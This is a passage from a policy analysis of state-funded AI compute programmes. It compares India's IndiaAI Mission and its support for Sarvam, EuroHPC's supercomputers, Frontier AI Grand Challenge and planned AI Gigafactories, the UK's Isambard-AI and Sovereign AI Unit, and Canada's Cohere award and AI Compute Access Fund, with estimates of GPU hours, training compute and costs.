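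Sarvam also promised to release the models under permissive licences. According to Outlook Business's *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, it decided to do so after public pressure from Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, and others. If the models are good enough to use, open weights are probably worth more to Indian developers than a 1–2% stake is to the treasury.

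### The models delivered by late 2026

Sarvam originally planned to build models with up to 120 billion parameters. In February 2026, about ten months after its selection, the company launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at a government AI summit. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* describes the smaller one as an open-source mixture-of-experts model that covers 22 Indian languages.

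A lack of compute probably didn't limit their size. Sarvam's allotment would have been enough to train a model with all 105 billion parameters active on 24 to 41 trillion tokens, several times as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1. Text in Indian languages is much scarcer. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that even 50,000 H100s won't help a developer with too little of it, and that only a small part of the mission's budget goes to datasets.

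BharatGen, Gnani and Soket also launched models at the summit. BharatGen's models handle many languages, and Gnani's model responds to speech with speech. On November 26, Chariot Artificial Intelligence followed with a language model in three sizes and a model that reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) calls Chariot one of the first four selected teams. Chariot was not on the original list, so it is presumably Soket or Gan under a new name.

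Chariot's most interesting contribution is a method for splitting text into tokens. Different Indian scripts often use different characters for the same sound, and a standard tokeniser treats these as unrelated. Chariot maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that what a model learns from Hindi can help it with Tamil. The company reports that OpenAI's tokeniser needs up to 2.5 times as many tokens for Indian text, so Chariot's method could cut the cost of processing that text by as much as 60%. Quality improves less, by 5–8% for the same compute.

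The models' scores are less well documented than their launches. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports an official claim that some of the models beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. This is plausible, since a specialised model can beat a general one on scripts that were rare in the general model's training data. But the claim comes from the government that paid for the models, and it is little evidence of their ability in coding, reasoning or agent tasks, on which Motif's model did so well.

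### Sarvam's private funding

Sarvam received state support more than a year before it raised large sums from investors. In June 2026 it raised $234 million in a round led by the IT company HCLTech, which included the American investors Bessemer and Khosla. By late October it had raised $346 million that year, 87% of all funding for startups building AI for Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). The $346 million is about 30 times Sarvam's 2025 subsidy.

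The order of events suggests that the GPUs helped Sarvam raise money. It could show investors a 105-billion-parameter model that it would have struggled to train with $41 million. But investors had backed the company before the state did, and they might have funded a smaller model anyway. Public GPUs weren't enough by themselves to attract large investments. Several other Indian-language AI startups also had state support, but all the others together raised only $53 million in 2026.

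### Promised, installed and used GPUs

The number of GPUs that companies promised grew much faster than the number they installed. In February 2025, MeitY said that 14,461 were running. Later that year the official total reached 34,333, but only about 17,374 were in operation, and Outlook Business reported warnings of a "supply crunch". Two of the first ten providers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed none of their GPUs by mid-year. Both said their contracts gave them until August 7, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

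The shortage then turned into a surplus. According to Economic Times figures cited by veda.ng, 33,099 GPUs had been committed, 12,638 were assigned to users and 7,418 were in use, or 22% of those committed. Takshashila puts the number in use at 15,114, but it may have counted assigned GPUs. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The providers initially bore the loss on idle chips, unlike in Korea, where the state had bought the chips that sat idle.

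A senior government official acknowledged in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At the providers' request, the government agreed to let them sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. It also plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners of its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, and allocate it to users as they apply.

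This protects the providers but moves the risk of idle GPUs to the state. Five years of 10,000 GPUs is 438 million GPU hours. At the two prices the official used as examples, 57 rupees for an Intel Gaudi 2 and 168 for an AMD MI300X, the state would have to pay 25 to 74 billion rupees. The upper figure is 71% of the mission's budget. Long contracts should be cheaper, and users will pay part of the cost, but if only a fifth of the GPUs find users, most of the time the state has bought will go unused.

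The mission has also been slow to spend. By February 9, 2026, it had received only 4 billion rupees from the treasury, according to the parliamentary reply that veda.ng analyses. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reported in the same month that compute subsidies had passed 11 billion rupees. IndiaAI can't have paid out more than about a third of this, so the larger figure must refer mostly to approvals. Low use may explain much of the low spending, because IndiaAI owes a subsidy only when somebody uses a GPU, so the gap doesn't prove that it paid providers late.

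### Who gets the subsidies

In mid-2025, Sarvam held 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs that IndiaAI had allocated and 88% of the subsidies, according to a press report reposted on a forum as *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. By October 2026, Sarvam's original award was less than a tenth of what model builders had received. The money is therefore less concentrated on one company, but model builders as a group still get 83% of it. Government bodies and state companies get 12.5%, ordinary startups and other recipients less than 4%, and researchers, students and fellows 0.8%. ThePrint found researchers whose subsidy was 18 rupees.

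Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object that the state is backing a few champions instead of creating conditions in which many companies can experiment. But Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, argues in Singh's article for concentrating GPUs on a few deserving developers, because scale matters so much for frontier models.

For most of 2026 the two groups did not compete for the same chips, although both arguments depend on that competition. Thousands of GPUs were idle, so IndiaAI could have served many more researchers without taking GPUs from Sarvam. The obstacles were eligibility rules, waiting times, short leases and the 60% of the bill that users must pay. A full subsidy for small academic projects would cost very little. Even ten times the researchers' current share would be about 1 billion rupees, roughly what Sarvam received in 2025.

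In November 2026 critics also attacked Sarvam for offering customers open models from other developers, including Chinese ones. *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (Amar Ujala, 2026) reports that the government denied Sarvam had misused its support, which was for developing Indian models, and that Sarvam said its commercial platform runs on GPUs it bought with private money. This answers the charge of misuse if Sarvam keeps those GPUs separate from the subsidised ones. But Sarvam presumably offers Chinese models because customers want them, which suggests that its own models don't yet meet all of their needs.

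## The European Union: shared supercomputers and one frontier award

The European Union supplies compute mainly through publicly owned supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the EU and participating countries fund together, buys the machines and gives researchers and companies time on them. Startups can get free GPU time within days. EuroHPC also provides compute for one large award for a general model, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won in June 2026. The award is smaller than its name suggests and probably provides about as much training compute as one finalist gets in South Korea's foundation model contest.

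### Buying machines together

Joint purchases let countries share the cost of machines that few would buy alone. EuroHPC and six countries are paying €388 million for LUMI-AI, a new supercomputer for Finland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The French state-owned company Bull will build it with AMD chips.

EuroHPC has bought 12 supercomputers so far. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-generation Nvidia GPUs. It ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, as EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports. A second machine of this class, Alice Recoque in France, will follow in 2027.

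EuroHPC is setting up 19 AI Factories around these machines. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI work with staff who help companies and researchers use it. Thirteen "antennas" also offer support to startups and smaller firms, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Some factories do not yet have their new machines.

### How companies get GPU time

EuroHPC runs three calls for industrial users. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center, gives their limits.

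| Call | GPU hours | Length of access | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

Large Scale has two cut-off dates a month, so even an applicant who just misses one should get an answer in about a month. That is faster than in India, where a large request can take six weeks.

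A Playground allotment is about as large as the biggest request that India's portal approves automatically, enough to adapt an existing model. The Large Scale maximum of 2.4 million GPU hours is much larger. On JUPITER, it would provide 2.0 to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 23% to 40% of peak speed, at least as much as the training compute of SK Telecom's A.X K1. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, which India's IT minister gave as the world price, the startup would save $6 million to $7 million. The same number of hours on an older machine, such as Leonardo in Italy, provides about a third as much compute.

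Time awarded through the calls is free, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. In return, users acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, contribute to events and submit a report when their time ends. These general duties don't require a company to publish its model.

Large companies have fewer options. Playground and Fast Lane are for startups and smaller firms. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, says other industrial users may pay for what they use. A large company can also join an EU-funded research project and apply through a separate call for such projects, or apply for Regular Access, which is open to commercial and scientific projects, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

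Free access is for "innovation purposes", which presumably covers developing a product but not running it for paying customers. A startup that trains a model at an AI Factory would therefore probably need other GPUs to sell access to it. Companies also share the machines with scientists, and EuroHPC can give industrial users no more than 30% of its share of computing time.

### The 2024 challenge

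The EU's first contest for supercomputer time was the Large AI Grand Challenge, which opened in November 2023 and drew 94 proposals. Four companies won in 2024 and shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours, according to LUMI, the Finnish supercomputing center. Unbabel of Portugal and Tilde of Latvia work on translation, Lingua Custodia of France on financial language, and Textgain of Belgium on detecting hate speech. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports five winning teams and quotes Enrique Lizaso Olmos, who runs the Spanish startup Multiverse Computing.

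Each winner had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and then had to release the model for non-commercial use or publish their findings. If the hours were split equally, each winner's 2 million hours on Leonardo would have been enough to train such a model on roughly 3 to 5 trillion tokens.

Tilde released TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters for European languages, in September 2025. Lingua Custodia, since renamed Dragon LLM, developed a new model design called Dragon. The first version has only 3.6 billion parameters, though larger ones are planned. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* credits Dragon with the quality of leading models, presumably those of similar size, at a third of the computing power. Both projects were useful for specialists, but neither produced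 a European competitor to the best general models.

### The rules of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission opened the second contest on February 13, 2026 and gave applicants two months to apply. This time it wanted a single winner to build a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The EU chose that winner in one round from written proposals, whereas Korea's contest compares teams' models and eliminates teams in stages.

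Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) sets out the entry rules. Applicants had to be established in the EU and under EU control, have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, and have expertise in all official EU languages. A private company had to lead each consortium. The new model has to use a modular design such as a mixture of experts, comply with the EU's AI Act, and have an open architecture and open weights.

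The track-record rule alone must have excluded nearly every European startup. It reduced the risk of giving a supercomputer to a team that couldn't use it, but it also meant the EU could not use the contest to find an unknown developer, the way Korea found Motif through its extra call.

The minimum size is a weaker requirement than it looks, because a developer can add experts to a mixture-of-experts model without adding much computation per token. The rule also excludes some good designs. Motif 3 has a high benchmark score, but at 314 billion parameters it would have been too small for the European challenge.

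Trabucchi writes in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that the winning proposal was the most convincing in strategic vision, ability to carry out the plan and potential impact. The Commission's announcement gives no scores and names no other applicants. Rejected teams may know more, but outsiders can't compare the proposals, whereas in Korea they could at least compare the teams' points.

### What 2.5% of EuroHPC can train

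The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, plus help from the AI Factories. EuroHPC did not convert this into GPUs, but a rough estimate is possible. JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, Leonardo 13,800, LUMI 11,900 and MareNostrum 5 in Spain 4,500. Their combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic equals that of about 37,500 H100s, and 2.5% of this is about 940. At 40% of peak, a year of training would give

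940 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (31.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 23%, the total would be 0.7 × 10²⁵. A finalist in Korea's contest gets slightly more compute in half the time. The estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra is 80 to 140 times the European award.

The prize comes to about 8.2 million H100 hours, which would be worth $20 million to $25 million at market prices. That is only three and a half times the Large Scale maximum, the most that ordinary applicants can request, and less than half of what India gave Sarvam in 2025. New machines could raise the figure a little. It would be lower if the 2.5% applies only to EuroHPC's share of the machines' time, since the countries that help pay for them also keep a share.

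EuroHPC may allow the winner to use the hours "on one or more" supercomputers. On JUPITER alone, the allotment could provide 4,000 linked GPUs for 85 days, enough for one serious training run. If the hours were split among four machines with different chips, they would be useful mostly for experiments.

### The award to EUROPA

On June 19, 2026, the European Commission announced that EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, had won. According to the announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium will produce an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn, a Milan company formerly called iGenius, makes models for banks, governments and heavy industry. Its partners include two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation.

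Some accounts of the award mention 6,000 Blackwell GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. This number appears in neither the Commission's announcement nor Domyn's (2026), and it is too large for the prize, because 6,000 B200s would equal more than a third of the capacity of EuroHPC's four largest machines. It more likely refers to Colosseum, a private supercomputer that Domyn is developing. Trabucchi gives Colosseum's planned speed as more than 115 exaflops. Nvidia advertises about 20 petaflops for each Blackwell GPU in four-bit arithmetic, so 115 exaflops would take about 5,750 GPUs.

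If Domyn finishes Colosseum in time and uses it for EUROPA, its own hardware could provide more compute than the prize. In six months, 5,750 B200s could perform 4.7 to 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times what the consortium gets from EuroHPC in a year. *AI firm Domyn bets on regulated industries to chase $1 trillion future* (Sergie, 2026) reports that the company also wants to spend $10 billion over three years on a supercomputer in Italy with Nvidia and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi.

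G42 also backs Domyn financially, which is awkward for a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on others. The entry rules required EU control, which the Commission presumably checked, and a minority shareholder from Abu Dhabi would not break them. But Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn declined to give Reuters details of its funding, so outsiders can't tell how much influence G42 has.

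The choice of Domyn seems to have drawn little published criticism, but the company's record gives some reason to doubt it. Domyn has the experience the rules required. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists Domyn-Large, with 263 billion parameters, and Colosseum-355B, with 355 billion. But Domyn has now promised to train a model of this kind from scratch, which the rules did not require applicants to have done before. Its earlier work also concentrated on regulated industries, and a model that answers a bank's database queries well may not be good at coding or agent tasks.

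Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, argues that Europe already has the hardware it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users. Training can take less, and JUPITER as a whole could train a large model. But EUROPA gets the equivalent of about 4% of JUPITER, and somebody will still have to pay for GPUs to run the finished model.

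*歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reports that by late October the planned size had reached about 500 billion parameters, with release due in 2027. On October 20, Domyn released Domyn Edge, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, which it trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of what the prize could provide. The release shows that Domyn can complete a training run on a EuroHPC machine, but it is little evidence of whether the company can keep thousands of GPUs working on a model over 100 times as large.

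### Mistral's private route

Mistral AI, the French developer of Europe's best-known models, has relied mostly on private compute, though it had early public help. When it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo as well as CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Two years later it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The French state investment bank Bpifrance also invested, so some public money reached Mistral as equity.

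In December 2025, Mistral released Mistral Large 3, an open-weights model with 675 billion parameters that it trained on 3,000 H200s. Europe had an open model well above the Grand Challenge's minimum size two months before the challenge opened. This weakens the case for the size target, but EUROPA could still add a fully reproducible model, which Domyn has promised and which requires publishing more than the weights. A second European developer of large models would also give customers a choice.

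Mistral now has far more hardware than the EU offered the winner. According to the training company Enterprise DNA (2026), its cloud service, Mistral Compute, runs on 13,800 GB300s, which contain GPUs of the same generation as the B300. At the B200's speed, these could perform 1.1 to 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, about 17 times as much as EUROPA's public allotment provides in a year. Mistral also has to serve customers with them, so it can't use them all for training, but it can choose when to start a large run without having to apply for compute.

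### State aid rules

EU law restricts a member state from giving a chosen developer free use of a large cluster. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally prohibits aid from state resources that favours particular companies, distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Free GPU time can count as aid, like cash, because it saves a company money that its competitors have to spend. Unless an exemption applies, the government must notify the Commission of the aid and wait for approval.

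Small amounts are exempt, up to €300,000 per company from one member state over three years. At an assumed €2.50 per H100 hour, that covers 120,000 GPU hours, or 27 GPUs for six months, which is about the average allotment from Korea's government pool.

Governments can also support research under a broader exemption, which usually requires the company to bear part of the cost. Under its 2023 version, they can pay half the cost of industrial research and a quarter of the cost of development closer to the market, with higher shares for smaller firms. Giving a thousand free B200s to a company the size of SK Telecom would not fit these limits, so a European government would need the Commission's approval. It might well get approval, since in 2023 the Commission let seven countries spend up to €1.2 billion on joint cloud projects. But approval takes time, and the government has to show that the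 benefits outweigh the harm to competitors.

EuroHPC has more freedom because money controlled by EU institutions generally doesn't count as state resources, though national contributions do. The EU could therefore give one consortium computing time worth over $20 million much more easily than Italy could have given the same amount to Domyn. Open calls also help, since an award that any qualified company could have applied for is easier to defend than a negotiated one. State aid rules leave large companies with an advantage, because they restrict what the state may give a startup but not what private investors may give its rivals.

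### The planned AI Gigafactories

To address the shortage of large clusters, the EU plans much bigger data centers called AI Gigafactories. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* added them to EuroHPC's mandate in January 2026. Private consortia will build and run them, and the EU and member states will buy some of their computing time in advance. A state that buys computing time at a market price through an open tender generally gives the seller no state aid, but letting a company use that time for free may still count as state aid to that company.

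The tender opened on July 30, 2026 and provides for up to seven sites. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum at 75,000 advanced AI chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones. If EuroHPC counts these in H100 equivalents, as it did for the first phase in its preliminary slides, the combined minimum for all seven sites would be 600,000, which is less than the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has.

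The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) lists the maximum EU payments. The last column gives the total for both phases across all sites of each size.

| Site | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (up to four) | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Large (up to three) | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

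Member states will match these sums, bringing public funding to €10 billion, and the Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors. Only the first phase, with €1 billion from the EU, is reasonably secure. Open Future also describes that amount as firm. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states have yet to agree on. A consortium that builds the first phase therefore can't be sure that its main public customer will pay for the second.

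The public sector's share of the computing capacity will roughly match its share of the funding. A draft of the regulation, as summarised by the Council of the EU (2025), capped the EU's guaranteed purchase at 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. If member states contributed an equal amount, the public share would be about a third, the same as €10 billion out of €30 billion. That money may buy less than a third of the machine's time, because prices also have to cover electricity, staff and profit. The EU will pass its time on to startups and other users, and the consortium can sell the rest.

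If EuroHPC had a third of a large site and lent all of it to one developer for six months, the developer could reach 1.2 to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Korea hopes to get from the 10,000 GPUs of its Frontier AI project. Such a loan is unlikely, since the same share has to serve researchers, small firms and public authorities. Consortia may also split a gigafactory between several locations or countries, which could win more governments' support but would make it much less useful for a single training run.

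In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites, according to its *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). But CCStartup reports that the long and complex formal tender has dampened the enthusiasm of Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Mistral was in talks to join a €10 billion French project. If that bid wins, Mistral will help run a site whose public users include its competitors. Korea's National AI Computing Center faces the same conflict of interest.

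All bids were originally due on November 12. Bids for the large sites closed on December 3, but EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC also required everyone who had already bid to resubmit, for technical reasons. Winners have up to 18 months to begin operating, so most of the new capacity won't be available before the second half of 2028.

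EUROPA is due to finish its model, and the European Future AI Lab is due to open, well before then. The lab is a public-private venture that European countries agreed to set up in December 2026. It will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. For at least its first year, the lab will have to rent GPUs or compete for time on EuroHPC's existing supercomputers.

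## The United Kingdom and Canada: public support for chosen companies

Like the EU, the United Kingdom lets startups use a public supercomputer, but the largest allotments of time go to companies that a state investment fund has picked. Canada is still planning its large public supercomputer. In the meantime, it has promised up to C$240 million to one developer, Cohere, and pays part of the cloud bills of 89 smaller companies. Neither country offers a new developer an easy way to get 1,000 GPUs for six months.

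### Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each of which combines a CPU with an H100-generation GPU. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The government will have invested about £350 million in the two machines by 2030, according to its *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

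The University of Bristol hosts and runs Isambard-AI but controls only 5% of its computing time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology allocates most of the rest, according to Williams (2025) in *The Isambard supercomputers*. The machine opened to companies and academics in July 2025. The university designed it partly for large-scale model training, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, and 1,000 GPUs are less than a fifth of the machine. But the usual allotments are far too small for a large training run.

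Two of the three ordinary application routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, are open all year. Gateway offers researchers and companies up to 10,000 GPU hours, and Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000, according to SETsquared (2025), a university partnership that supports startups. Gateway users have three months to use their hours. Startup Networks' *Access to Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* lists first experiments and software tests among Gateway's purposes. Users get computing time but no money. UKRI, the national research funding agency, extends projects only in exceptional cases.

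### The Sovereign AI Unit

Much larger allotments come through the Sovereign AI Unit, which the government launched in April 2026 with £500 million. Like a venture capital fund, it buys shares, investing £1 million to £10 million per company, and it can also give a company up to 1 million GPU hours (Lewis Silkin, *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent*, 2026). It also offers help with visas, data and selling to the government. The GPU hours are on the Isambard-AI supercomputer (University of Bristol, *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*).

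A company doesn't have to sell shares to get GPUs. The unit made its first equity investment in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and gave six other startups computing time. In return, according to the UK government, the unit got a right of first refusal on future investments in at least some of them. Such a right normally lets its holder invest before the company can accept the same terms from someone else. South Korea, by contrast, plans to require equity in return for support in its Frontier AI project.

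One million GPU hours would cost about £2 million at world prices of $2.50 to $3 an hour, and the startup gives up no shares when it receives them. But other investors have less reason to spend weeks assessing a startup if the state can then take their place, so the state's right to do so could later make fundraising harder or lower the price investors offer.

The table shows how much can be done with each allotment. The last column assumes H100s running at 23% to 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

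| Allotment | GPU hours | How long it would run 1,000 GPUs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 10 hours | 0.8–1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 20 hours | 1.6–2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | 42 days | 0.8–1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| For comparison, 1,000 GPUs for six months | 4.4 million | 182 days | 3.6–6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

None of these would be enough for a large general model by current standards. A startup with the full million hours could train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 5 to 8 trillion tokens if it used none of the hours for experiments. That model could be useful, especially in a specialised field, but it would take at most 70% of the compute used for SK Telecom's A.X K1. GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have taken 660 to 1,150 times as much compute as the startup's model would. India gave Sarvam nearly 18 times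 as many hours as the UK's maximum, which is also less than half of what a company can request through EuroHPC's Large Scale call.

Higher limits would quickly exhaust the machine. In about three months, the unit received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can provide at most

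5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours a year

so meeting all the requests would take the whole machine for 17 months and leave nothing for researchers. The unit responded in June by doubling the computing time available to the startups it supports. Applicants wanted to build frontier models, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms, among other things. Most of these projects don't need a general model of their own, so allotments of a million hours or less may well suit them.

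Giving one developer all of Isambard-AI's GPUs wouldn't close the gap to the frontier either. In six months, they could perform 2.0 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 2–4% of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra. Backing many specialised companies is therefore reasonable given the country's hardware. The £500 million could rent more GPUs, but the unit also plans to spend it on datasets and automated laboratories. It offered grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for these between April and June, according to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency.

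### What Canada's C$240 million bought

Canada, by contrast, gave its largest award to a single established developer, Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019 that makes language models for businesses. The government launched its C$2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy on December 5, 2024, and promised Cohere up to C$240 million the next day (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024).

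The money helps Cohere buy computing time rather than chips. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, reports that the company is spending C$725 million on compute from a new data center and that the state covers up to a third of that amount. The American cloud company CoreWeave builds and operates the center in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere is the anchor tenant, the large customer whose commitment makes construction worthwhile. Other companies can rent GPUs there too.

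Neither the Canadian government nor Cohere appears to have published the number of GPUs. At world prices, C$240 million (about US$167 million in March 2025) would buy 56 to 67 million H100 hours, or 13 to 15 times what 1,000 GPUs provide in six months. The actual amount depends on Cohere's contract with CoreWeave. Some of the money may also pay workers who label data or grade a model's answers, since the agreement's title in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register mentions an "annotator workforce".

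The register describes the award as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution", so Cohere may have to return part of it under conditions the register doesn't list. The agreement runs from March 2025 to April 2049, much longer than any GPU stays useful, presumably to leave time for repayments. Nothing in the register or the government's announcements suggests that the state received shares, so if Cohere becomes very valuable, the public would benefit through taxes and perhaps repayments rather than ownership.

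The Canadian government seems to have chosen Cohere without a contest among developers. The award came from the AI Compute Challenge, a C$700 million programme for new data centers that has an application process, but the government named Cohere only a day after launching the strategy. A senior official told Hemmadi that Cohere was the only Canadian AI company large enough to persuade a cloud company to build new infrastructure in Canada. This is a sensible reason to choose an anchor tenant, but it means a company had to be large already to qualify.

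The official also said the government wanted Cohere to remain Canadian. Cohere had been training its models on American infrastructure, including Google's, because it couldn't get enough computing power at home. The subsidy may therefore have affected where Cohere trains its models more than which models it can train, although a large block of reserved GPUs is valuable anywhere when GPUs are scarce.

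Canadian data center operators objected that public money was helping to finance an American competitor. Cohere had chosen CoreWeave in a competitive process, and the official said the choice was Cohere's to make. That answers a charge of favouritism towards CoreWeave but not the complaint about sovereignty, because an American company still controls the computers in Ontario, and American authorities can demand data that American providers store abroad. The official expected later awards to go mostly to Canadian compute suppliers and said the Cohere deal was probably a one-off.

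### Paying smaller companies' bills

The AI Compute Access Fund supports companies with fewer than 500 employees. It started with C$300 million and received another C$700 million under a new AI strategy in 2026. By late November it had committed C$118 million to 89 companies, according to Riehl (2026), in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. That averages C$1.3 million per company, and the total is less than half of Cohere's maximum. The largest awards in the first round were about C$3.4 million, according to ProposalForge's *AI Compute Access Fund*.

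The fund pays up to half of the first C$5 million of a project's compute costs, or up to 80% if the company rents from a Canadian-owned provider. Until November 2026 the higher rate was two-thirds, and renting from a foreign cloud company could qualify. Under the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry, multinationals counted as Canadian if they had a registered Canadian company and kept the computers and data in the country. CoreWeave's Ontario center, which the government helped Cohere to use, could have met that definition but presumably doesn't meet the new one, so small companies would get the lower rate for renting there.

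Recipients can use the money to train models, adapt existing ones or serve customers. South Korea's GPU pool forbids commercial services, so the fund is more useful to a company with a finished product. The state claims no intellectual property, and companies whose work has strong public benefits may not have to repay anything. But recipients have to pay their cloud bills first and then claim the money back, so the fund lowers the cost of compute but doesn't solve a shortage of cash.

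It has also been slow. The first call closed on July 31, 2025, and ISED aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days, or by early December at the latest. The government announced the first 44 awards in May 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026) and another 45 in November, almost 16 months after the call closed. Companies can normally claim only costs incurred after they sign an agreement. Under the 2025 rules, projects must end by March 2028, so a company that signed in November 2026 could claim about 16 months of costs instead of the planned maximum of three years.

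| Programme | Federal money | Recipients | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award to Cohere | Up to C$240 million | 1 | Agreement signed in March 2025 |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$1 billion, of which C$118 million committed | 89 | Open only to health and life sciences companies |
| Public supercomputer | About C$890 million | None announced | Applications closed on June 1, 2026 |

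### The public supercomputer and the 500-megawatt pledge

Canada's closest equivalent to Isambard-AI would be its planned supercomputer. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* offers a university or non-profit organisation about C$890 million over seven years to build and run it. Companies can join a bid but not lead one. Canadian institutions must decide who uses the machine, which rules out the arrangement Cohere has with CoreWeave.

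The budget also has to cover years of operation, so the machine may not be much larger than Isambard-AI. If the builder spent all C$890 million on GPUs, it could buy about 7,700 at the average price South Korea paid in 2025, or 4,000 newer ones at the price Korea budgeted for 2026. It will have to spend much of the money on other things, although it can add funds from partners and provinces.

Under ISED's *Program guide*, the builder should provide a significant level of service about 18 months after signing an agreement. If the builder signs in early 2027, the first users could start in the second half of 2028. The national AI strategy sets a later target of 2031, according to New Space Economy. The builder must reserve some computing time for companies and may charge them for private work, but ISED has not set their share or the size of individual allotments.

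In its November 2026 budget, the government also promised to help Canadian AI companies access 500 megawatts of computing power. That would be enough for about 185,000 chips at the 2.7 kilowatts per chip planned for Haenam. Scott (2026) reports in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* that the government wants to use backstops (promises to pay if a customer can't) and offtake agreements (promises to buy a facility's output). It does not plan to buy all the chips itself.

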